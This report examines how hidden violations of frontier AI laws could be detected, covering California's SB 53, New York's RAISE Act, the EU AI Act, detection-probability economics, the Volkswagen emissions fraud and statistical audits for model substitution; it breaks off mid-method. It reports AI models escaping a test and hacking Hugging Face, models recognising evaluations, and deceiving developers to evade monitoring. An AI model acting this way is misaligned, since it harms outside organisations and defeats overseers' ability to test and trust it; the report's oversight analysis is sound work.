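# How hidden violations of AI regulation are detected, and the role of insiders

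## What AI laws require and what counts as a hidden violation

Since 2025, laws have begun to impose binding duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies must assess whether a model could contribute to a disaster, publish and follow a policy for managing that risk, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Separate rules limit who may buy the chips that such models run on.

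Most of the evidence about whether AI companies comply with the law is on their own computers or known to their staff. A developer can therefore knowingly break a rule and hide it from the regulator. Tax offices, environmental agencies and arms inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. It is recent in AI because there were few binding rules until recently.

### The rules

California has the oldest American state law on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers every "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP (computer arithmetic operations), a rough measure of a model's size. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers,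 those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, its policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The company largely decides what to promise in its framework, but it violates the law if it breaks a promise it has published.

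Other duties concern information. A large developer must publish, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. It can do this in a system card, the document on tests and safeguards that developers publish with a model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and refrain from false statements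 about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause names only large developers.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat California's definitions almost word for word, but both shorten the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer can have violated them. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

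The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on general-purpose models, those able to do a wide range of tasks, starting at about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. According to a comparison of these laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the EU's AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. Providers must assess and reduce risks, secure their models, and track and report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice sets out how. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way.

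Companies have had to comply with these duties since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that from that date the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines.

American export controls on AI chips bind sellers and middlemen as well as developers. Since October 2022, anyone shipping advanced AI chips to China and certain other destinations has needed a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The US government has changed the list of chips and destinations several times. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau can also impose a civil penalty of twice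 the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | In force | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days; no false statements | January 1, 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
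| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
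| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Providers above 10²⁵ FLOP, with exceptions | Assess and reduce risks; secure models; report serious incidents | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US chip export controls | Anyone who exports or passes on controlled chips | Obtain a licence; state the buyer and use truthfully | October 2022, with many changes since | Bureau of Industry and Security; Department of Justice for crimes | Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison. Civil: usually twice the transaction's value |

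The Illinois penalties come from the bill as the state Senate passed it.

California's maximum penalty is much smaller than the EU's. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53, and a far smaller share for the biggest. In the EU, 3% of turnover exceeds the €15 million figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €300 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some incident categories to cases that result in actual harm.

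### Violations that are hidden, and conduct that only looks like it

A hidden violation is a breach of a binding rule that the violator knows about and conceals from the regulator. For example, suppose a developer has a binding framework that requires it to test whether its model can help with biological weapons before every release. The developer commits a hidden violation if it knowingly skips the test to meet a launch date and reports in its system card that the model passed.

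In this report, a violation is hidden if the regulator doesn't know about it, whether or not the public does. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a company can admit a violation to the state without the public finding out. That violation would not count as hidden, because the authority that could act on it already knows.

An open breach is visible to the public. If a large developer released a new model in California without publishing a risk summary, anyone could see online that it was missing. The Attorney General might not sue, but no one would have to uncover the violation.

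In a disputed reading, the two sides may agree about the facts but disagree about the law. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews (2026) reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that the case raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that have not yet reached the market, so a company could argue that the Act does not cover a model that escaped during testing. But a company that privately thinks the rule applies, and keeps quiet because it can plausibly argue otherwise, is close to a hidden violation, and outsiders will struggle to distinguish this from sincere disagreement.

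A company can also commit a breach without noticing it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor every internal AI agent, but a configuration error leaves a tenth of them unwatched. The developer has failed to comply with its framework, and SB 53's penalty clause does not require that it knew. But nobody is hiding anything, and the remedy is better internal checking. The breach becomes a hidden violation once an engineer spots the error and a manager tells them to leave it alone.

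California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, which gives a careless company some reason not to look. New York's 72-hour deadline can also start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by declining to draw the conclusion.

Finally, dangerous conduct is not a hidden violation if no rule forbids it. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. The law's definition of a critical safety incident shows how that can happen. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion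 in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Many alarming events meet none of these conditions. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

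Because the laws differ, a developer that tells nobody about an incident may be hiding a breach of its European commitments without breaking any Californian rule. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers set during training, which let anyone who has them run the model. In California, the developer has to report the theft as unauthorised access only if it results in death or bodily injury. In Europe, a company that has signed the Code of Practice has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which under the Code includes the theft of weights.

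A developer could also hide that it is covered by the law, by passing the 10²⁶ threshold and not saying so. California's legislators seem to have seen this problem, because they told the state's Department of Technology to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered when it proposes updates to the definitions each year.

### Detection, proof and enforcement

Detection means that someone outside the concealment, ultimately the regulator or the public, learns of the violation. Proof means that the regulator can show it to a court, and enforcement means that a penalty follows. A case can stall at any of these points. An anonymous message saying that a company skipped a safety test may be true and still prove nothing. Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Even with the internal emails in hand, the Attorney General would have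 to show that a statement was materially false and deal with the defence that it was reasonable and made in good faith.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face hack shows how far apart the stages are, even when the event is public. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August 2026. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit followed in mid-November, and Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has yet tested those allegations.

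Enforcement in Europe is at the evidence-gathering stage. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A provider can be fined just for giving incomplete or misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so a company that wants to keep a breach hidden may have to commit a second one when questioned.

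None of this starts until someone learns that there is something to ask about. That can happen through three detection channels:

- A test: someone examines the model or the company's safeguards directly and finds that they do not behave as the rule demands.
- A discrepancy: two accounts or measurements of the same thing, such as declared computing and actual electricity use, fail to agree.
- An insider report: a person who knows of the violation through work for or with the company, including a contractor, supplier or former employee, tells someone able to act.

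### Why self-reporting makes detection matter

Under SB 53, the developer writes the framework, runs the assessments, judges the results and summarises them for the public. It also initially decides whether an event was a critical safety incident. Officials mostly see documents the developer has written about itself. The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, which preserves evidence for a later case. SB 53 does not give officials the power to inspect a developer's computers or test its models. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but first needs a reason to investigate.

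A competently written false safety summary looks just like a true one, so the ban on false statements deters a developer only if it thinks someone might compare the summary with what happened.

A developer under pressure can lawfully promise less. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address but leaves most of the substance to the company. A company that no longer wants to run a costly test can amend its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. This option ought to make some hidden violations unnecessary, but it is less useful to a company that has already broken its promise or would find the public change embarrassing.

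According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies gain the means to verify what the companies claim. The case for this approach is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and that a law which produces evidence now will help legislators write better rules later. The statute already places this trust in companies, but verification is less developed. Singer and colleagues write that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

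Illinois goes furthest among the states. Its auditors will see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer, and their fee cannot depend on what they find. But the developer still chooses and pays them, and can forbid them to copy anything or take notes. They will check whether the developer followed its own framework and published what it was required to. METR observes that the law does not direct them to judge whether the models are safe. The first audits are at least a year away.

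## The probability that a hidden violation comes to light

The detection probability of a hidden violation is the chance that the regulator or the public learns of it within a stated time. The figure means little without that time, because a violation with a 15% chance of surfacing each year has a 39% chance of surfacing within three years and an 80% chance within ten. The probability affects whether a company expects to benefit from concealment and whether officials hear of a danger while they can still act on it.

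### When breaking the rule pays

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from using their time and resources in another way. For a company that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, this becomes a simple comparison. It breaks the rule when

gain > p × penalty,

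where p is the chance that it pays the penalty. Becker's p is the probability of conviction. Because some cases stall between detection and a court judgment, using the detection probability for p makes a law look more of a deterrent than it is.

Suppose a developer gains $50 million by releasing a model on schedule instead of delaying it for a test that its safety framework requires. California can fine it at most $1 million per violation, so even if the state were certain to detect the violation, the developer would still be $49 million ahead after paying the fine. The Attorney General might find several violations in one release, such as the skipped test and the false summary, but it would take 50 maximum fines to cancel the gain.

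Becker pointed out that catching offenders is expensive, while a higher fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can therefore save money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. A low cap on fines rules this out. It also means better detection cannot deter a violation this profitable unless exposure harms the company in some way besides the fine.

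*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses an earlier estimate that a company loses about 25% of its share value when a fraud comes to light. Almost all of that loss is reputational, meaning that investors, suppliers and customers deal with the company on worse terms afterwards. The table shows the example recomputed for a developer worth $10 billion.

| What exposure costs the developer | Total | Detection probability needed to cancel a $50 million gain |
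|---|---|---|
| The fine alone | $1 million | Impossible |
| The fine, plus $99 million in lawsuits and lost contracts | $100 million | 50% |
| The fine, plus 5% of the company's value | $501 million | 10% |
| The fine, plus 25% of the company's value | $2.5 billion | 2% |

The last row is probably too optimistic for AI safety rules. The 25% figure comes from financial fraud, which cheats the same investors who then push down the share price. A skipped safety test mainly endangers third parties, and customers may not mind much if the product works.

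Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to a change in the chance of punishment than to a change in its size. In the model, this means that offenders like risk. If executives like risk too, a 2% chance of losing $2.5 billion deters them less than a 50% chance of losing $100 million, although the expected loss is $50 million in both cases.

Dyck and colleagues observe that managers who own little of a company's stock might break the law even when the company stands to lose by it. Suppose a manager earns a $1 million bonus for launching on time and owns 0.1% of the developer. If exposure costs the company $501 million, the manager's share of the loss is about $500,000, so the bonus exceeds the loss even if exposure is certain. If the manager also faces dismissal, a fine or prison, and would pay $5 million to avoid it, a detection probability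 of about 18% is enough to deter. Becker converts prison into money by adding lost earnings to the value a person puts on freedom, which makes prison more costly for the well paid.

Some violations profit the violator for as long as they stay hidden. To deter these, the fine must be at least the yearly illicit gain divided by the yearly probability of detection, according to a rule from cartel research given in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019). A developer that saves $10 million a year by not monitoring its internal AI agents, with a 10% chance of discovery each year, would need to face a fine of at least $100 million.

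### How the three channels combine

Suppose that each of the three channels exposes a hidden violation at a constant yearly rate: a for tests, b for discrepancies and c for insider reports. The chance that tests fail to expose it for t years is exp(−at), and the other two channels work the same way. If the channels are independent, the violation stays hidden only by escaping all three, so the three chances multiply. The probability that it surfaces within t years is therefore

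1 − exp(−(a + b + c)t).

This example uses annual detection rates of 0.05 for tests, 0.05 for discrepancies and 0.10 for insiders. The rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI companies. Each channel looks weak on its own, because a rate of 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance of detection in any one year. Together, the three channels have an 18% chance of exposing the violation within a year, 63% within five years and 86% within ten. The insider channel alone would reach only 39% in five years.

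A regulator that assumes the three means of detection are independent may greatly overestimate the chance of exposure. For example, a company might confine the forbidden work to a separate model, tell only a handful of trusted staff and never give the model to outside evaluators. Tests would then miss the violation, and there would be no insider reports if the staff stayed loyal. With only discrepancies left, at a rate of 0.05 per year, the chance of exposure within five years would fall from 63% to 22%, and the average wait would rise from 5 years to 20.

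Detection channels can also strengthen each other. An evaluator can learn from an anonymous message what to test, and an unusual electricity bill can lead to a subpoena that requires employees to answer questions under oath. In such cases the formula underestimates the probability of detection.

Detection rates also depend on the violator. Heyes (1994) writes that firms have found various ways to reduce their "inspectability" to environmental inspectors. Other economists describe this as investing in concealment. Concealment can be expensive. Dyck and colleagues cite the Japanese company Olympus, which hid a $730 million loss for 20 years through accounting tricks and bad acquisitions. The acquisitions alone cost it $300 million. But a company with more to gain from a violation can afford to spend more on hiding it, so the most profitable violations may be the least likely to be detected.

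### Estimating what nobody has found

Official records contain only the violations that were detected. If a regulator catches 5 companies out of 100, it may have caught all 5 violators or a tenth of 50. The share caught is the product of two unknowns, the rate of violation and the probability of detection. To separate them, researchers need something that changes the probability of detection without changing the number of violations.

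Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American public companies. One client was the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001 and destroyed Andersen's reputation. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had a strong incentive to uncover any fraud they inherited. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for fraud like Enron's. Nobody had expected this extra scrutiny, so companies that were already committing fraud had not planned for it.

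The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The calculation assumes that the clients had committed fraud as often as other companies before Andersen's collapse, and that all of the clients' fraud came out afterward. The detection probability in normal times is then the share of other companies exposed, divided by the share of Andersen clients exposed.

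The largest sample consists of restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, excluding those that fix clerical errors. The published totals imply that about 51 of the 353 Andersen clients (14.4%) had a restatement, compared with 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34. The same ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed. It was higher for two broader measures, at 0.47 for securities-fraud lawsuits and 0.52 for enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator.

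Dyck and colleagues' best estimate of the probability that a fraud comes to light is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so about two frauds in three stay hidden. The estimate pools the two measures covering the frauds that a new auditor was most likely to catch. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later surfaced. Dividing that by 0.33 gives the study's headline estimate that about 10% were committing one, whether or not it surfaced.

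The estimate assumes that clients of Andersen, Enron's auditor, were no more prone to fraud than other companies. The study compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. It also repeated the experiment for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. This is also some evidence against the possibility that the scrutiny only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. If it had, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer frauds left to find in the later period.

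The objection that the samples are small is harder to dismiss. The estimate of 0.29 for frauds exposed by auditors rests on 21 cases, about 7 of them at Andersen clients, and it doubles to 0.59 when communications and transport companies are left out. The estimate for restatements barely changes, which makes it the most robust, but it covers the mildest misconduct, and a restatement need not involve fraud. In the securities-fraud cases, no court established intent because the companies settled.

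The second assumption cannot be strictly true, because new auditors also miss fraud. If they missed any at former Andersen clients, the real detection probability is below one-third. The general alarm after Enron probably also exposed more fraud than usual at the other companies, which would again make one-third too high. One-third is therefore better read as a ceiling. A 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales had put the share at a quarter. Another model they cite, which covers a wider range of accounting manipulation, gives only 6%.

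Jonathan Feinstein's *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) presents a method that can estimate the probability of detection from ordinary inspection records, so regulators don't have to wait for a rare event such as an auditor's collapse. The method relies on some inspectors finding more violations than others. If two inspectors check similar cases and one finds twice as many violations, the difference probably lies in the inspectors.

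*An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applied this approach to audits that the US Internal Revenue Service ran in 1982 and 1985 to measure compliance. One equation predicts how much a taxpayer evades from income, tax rate, occupation and similar facts. A second predicts what fraction of the evasion an examiner finds, with a separate term for each of the 43 busiest examiners in each year. Fitting both equations together to the evasion that examiners found gives an estimate of what they missed. By this estimate, examiners found about half of all evasion on average, so each dollar they detected implied $1.94 of actual evasion in 1982 and $1.96 in 1985.

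Feinstein warns that the method is better at ranking examiners than at measuring the absolute level of detection. It is hard to tell from the data whether evasion is common and often missed or rare and usually caught. In effect, the model uses the best examiners as its standard, on the assumption that they find somewhere between 75% and over 90% of evasion. Examiners also seemed slightly worse at catching inflated deductions than hidden income, which looks wrong because deductions leave a paper trail. However, the results were close to the IRS's own estimate, which it made by having examiners with extra records check some returns again. The two estimates of total lost tax for 1987 were $83.7 billion and $84.9 billion.

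The 50% applies only to returns that the IRS audited. Taxpayers who are not audited cannot be caught this way, so the overall probability of detection is lower. Feinstein had earlier applied the same approach to a subject closer to AI safety. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) drew on more than a thousand inspections and examined how detection rates varied between inspectors.

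### Yearly rates and the cartel figure

Studies of cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to fix prices, have estimated the yearly chance of detection. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimated that a price-fixing conspiracy in the United States had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indictment in a given year. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) found about 13% for the European Union with the same method, and García-Verdugo and colleagues found 10.7% for Spain.

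The 13% to 17% is an upper limit on the yearly chance that a cartel is discovered, though people often misquote it as the share of cartels that get caught. The method starts from how long discovered cartels lasted, typically five to seven years, and works back to the yearly chance that a cartel ends. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us...*, point out that cartels also end because their members fall out or the market changes. If 15% of cartels end each year, the authorities might discover 12% while 3% collapse unnoticed, or the reverse. The durations would be the same in both cases, but the authorities would eventually catch about 80% of cartels in the first and about 20% in the second. The durations therefore can't be used to estimate how many cartels escape. Harrington admits that he also treated the yearly figure as the share caught in an earlier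 paper.

A hidden violation of an AI rule can also end without anyone discovering it. The company may retire the model, quietly start running the test it had been skipping, or amend its framework so that the practice becomes legal. At the total detection rate of 0.2 from the earlier example, if violations last a year on average and nobody investigates after they end, only about 17% ever surface (0.2 divided by 1.2). If they last five years on average, half do. Short product cycles can therefore keep violations hidden even if the detection channels are as good as in other industries.

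### Surfacing in time

A violation may come to light too late. The frauds in Dyck and colleagues' data had typically run for two to three years, and discovered cartels last longer. That delay may be tolerable for price-fixing, where a court can order repayment. It is much worse if a developer releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, because the danger begins on the day of release. If thieves copy the model's weights, a later penalty cannot recover the copies.

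If a developer skips a dangerous-capability test on a model it will replace after six months, and the total detection rate is 0.2 a year, the chance that anyone finds out before the model is replaced is about 10%. Raising that chance to 50% would take a rate of about 1.4 a year, seven times as high. Late discovery can still deter future violations, since a company that expects to be exposed years later has a reason to comply now. That incentive is weaker if the managers responsible expect to have left by then, or if the company expects the profits from an early release to far exceed any later penalty.

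An authority can also take time to believe a warning after it arrives, and a formula for how fast information arrives leaves out this delay. Dyck and colleagues note that the SEC received six substantive complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff, whose investment business was a fraud, and did not act on them.

### What carries over to AI

The one-third estimate comes from a system with compulsory outside audits, a long-established regulator and lawyers who profit from finding fraud. Dyck and colleagues describe law firms filing suits and searching a company's financial reports whenever its share price drops sharply. For securities fraud, they estimated a detection probability of 0.47 at large companies but 0.29 at smaller ones, probably because smaller companies have less money for lawyers to win. A breach of a safety framework may not affect a share price or cause a loss that anyone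 could sue over. Financial fraud also tends to leave false entries in accounts that a new auditor can re-examine, while a skipped test may leave only a gap in the records. These differences suggest that violations could be less likely to be detected in AI than in finance, at least until outside audits begin.

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so journalists, researchers and officials can watch each of them far more closely than anyone watches the average public company. This scrutiny helps most with detecting conduct that outsiders can observe, and much less with detecting whether a company ran a test on its own computers.

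The small number of companies also makes the detection probability very hard to measure. If five developers are each hiding one violation, and each violation has a total detection rate of 0.2 a year, there is a 37% chance that none surfaces in the first year. At a rate of 0.1, the chance is 61%. A year without a scandal is therefore weak evidence that companies are obeying the law. Feinstein's method needs many inspections by many inspectors, which AI regulators will not have for years.

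Regulators could measure one part of this probability sooner, which is how often evaluations miss violations. Feinstein suggested giving a set of reference cases to outstanding examiners and using the results to calibrate the other examiners. An AI regulator could do something similar by sending a second, stronger team to repeat some evaluations and counting the violations the first team missed. The count would be a minimum, because both teams could miss the same well-hidden violation.

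## Testing, and why a product can pass while breaking the rule

A compliance test examines a product and compares the result with what a rule requires. It can miss a violation even if the testers make no mistakes, because a pass is only evidence of compliance if three premises hold:

- The tested product is the one people use.
- The product behaves the same way in the test as it does in use.
- The test measures what the rule is about.

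A carmaker could send the laboratory a specially prepared car, and an AI company could give evaluators one version of a model and release another. A single car could also run cleanly in the laboratory and pollute on the road. Some rules cover what the developer does rather than the product itself. If a developer skips a biological-weapons test that it promised to run, the model may still be harmless, so an outside evaluator's finding that it is harmless doesn't show whether the developer kept its promise.

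### The Volkswagen diesel case

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which can cause lung disease. US regulators limit these emissions and check new models with a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen advertised its diesels as clean, but *Disclosure-Driven Crime* (Nelson, 2019) reports that keeping nitrogen oxides within the US limit damaged the engines unless the company added expensive and inconvenient equipment.

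Volkswagen installed software that recognised the laboratory test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) September 2015 notice of violation to the company, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During the test, the car runs on rollers at official speeds and nobody needs to steer. The Conversation explains that when the readings matched the test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. At all other times it used a "road calibration" that let far more pollution through.

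Researchers exposed this fraud without looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads, where it expected cars to be cleaner than in Europe. The engineers put a portable analyser in each car and connected it to the exhaust pipe. They tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 on motorways, in city traffic and in the hills of California, and drove the Passat to Seattle and back.

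Both Volkswagens stayed within the limit on laboratory rollers. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment or ordinary traffic probably did not explain the Volkswagen results. But it exceeded the limit on hilly rural roads, which the laboratory test does not imitate. A car can therefore pollute more on the road than in the test even if nobody cheated.

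The university published its results in May 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen told the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) that technical faults and unexpected driving conditions were to blame. It recalled the cars in December 2014 for an update that was supposed to fix the problem. CARB tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road and found only limited improvement. It then varied its tests to find out what the cars were doing, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results.

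The agencies made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors and told CARB that the cars treated emissions differently on rollers and on the road, according to the statement of facts in the company's plea agreement. Volkswagen formally admitted to the software on September 3, and the EPA announced the violation on September 18.

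The plea agreement dates the conspiracy from May 2006 to November 2015, according to Nelson. Volkswagen had installed the software in almost 600,000 cars sold in the United States. On the road, those cars emitted up to 40 times the legal level of pollution. A civil complaint alleged that Audi, part of the Volkswagen group, had an early version of the software by 1999. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

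Many people inside the company must have known. Volkswagen's supplier Bosch wrote the basic engine software, and according to The Conversation, engineers from both companies would have reviewed its settings and tested the cars on public roads before production. Either a large group falsified the test records, or accurate records showed that the pollution controls were off in normal driving and the engines went into production anyway. German newspapers reported that Bosch may have warned Volkswagen in 2007 that its plans were illegal, and that senior managers heard about the issue in 2011. Yet nobody inside appears to have told the authorities before road tests exposed the cheating. Nelson argues that top executives demanded results without asking about methods, which left middle managers free to organise the fraud and suppress dissent.

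Competitors had grounds for suspicion too. Bob Lutz, a former vice-chairman of General Motors, had long pressed his engineers to match the apparent efficiency of Volkswagen's diesels, but they never could. The discrepancy became public only when someone measured the exhaust outside the laboratory.

Even then, the agencies got an admission only after 16 months and a threat to block a year's sales. They could make that threat because a new car model needs their approval before it goes on sale. California cannot make the same threat to AI developers, because SB 53 does not require approval before a release. The EU's AI Office has more power because it can order a provider to take corrective measures.

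### Tests that the product can recognise

Smartphone makers have cheated on performance tests in the same way. In 2013, the technology website AnandTech reported that many of them had written firmware that compared the name of the running app with a list of known tests. If the name matched, the phone ran its processor at full speed continuously, which would have drained the battery and overheated the phone in ordinary use.

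Recent AI models often recognise when they are being evaluated, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will behave as well for its users as it does in a test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, whereas a model can learn to recognise evaluations during training without anyone intending it. A developer that reports this problem openly is not concealing anything. A developer would come close to a hidden violation if it knew that a good result depended on the model recognising the test, and still presented that result as proof of safety.

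The nearest equivalent of a road test is to examine a model's behaviour in ordinary use. AISI's earlier report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats monitoring during use and investigating incidents as parts of oversight, alongside audits before release. This is difficult for a regulator because the records of ordinary use belong to the company. Anyone can rent a Volkswagen and test it on the road, but only the developer can see what its model does for millions of customers or for its own staff.

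### Checking which model a company serves

Most customers send requests to an AI model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), and they can't see which model wrote the answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes model substitution, in which a provider advertises one model and, intentionally or not, answers with another, such as a smaller model from the same family. Research on substitution mostly concerns customers who pay for an expensive model and get a cheap one. But a safety evaluation also loses its value if the public gets a different model from the one the evaluators tested.

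Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical check that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor collects a set of answers from a trusted copy of the declared model and an equal number from the API, using the same prompts and settings. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they contain the same token (a word or part of a word). The auditor then calculates

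distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the API set − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. Chance alone can make it slightly larger, so the auditor needs to know how much. In simulations, Gao and colleagues drew both sets from the trusted model 1,000 times and recorded the distances. The test flags an API only if its distance is larger than about 95% of these, so it wrongly flags an honest provider about 5% of the time.

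The test used 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a short passage from Wikipedia, with an average of 10 answers per prompt. With these 250 answers, it had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical altered model about three times in four. The alterations included watermarks and quantisation, which saves computing by storing the model's numbers less precisely. A harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, detected every swap between different models except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

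Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted two levels of numerical precision as legitimate, flagged a service only if it differed from both, and lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%. At that rate, fewer than one of 31 honest services would fail on average, but 11 of the audited services failed, including every one from Perplexity. Some services were further from Meta's published model than an entirely different model would have been. An audit on one set of prompts cost less than $1.

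A failed audit shows that the answers differ, but not why. The provider may have used a cheaper model, quantised the right one or made a mistake in its settings. The study disclosed that one of its authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed.

A provider could also swap the model for only some requests, which makes detection much harder. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this case. The auditor runs the declared model and measures how improbable each returned answer is under that model, compared with the answers the model typically generates. Each answer's score is this difference divided by its standard deviation.

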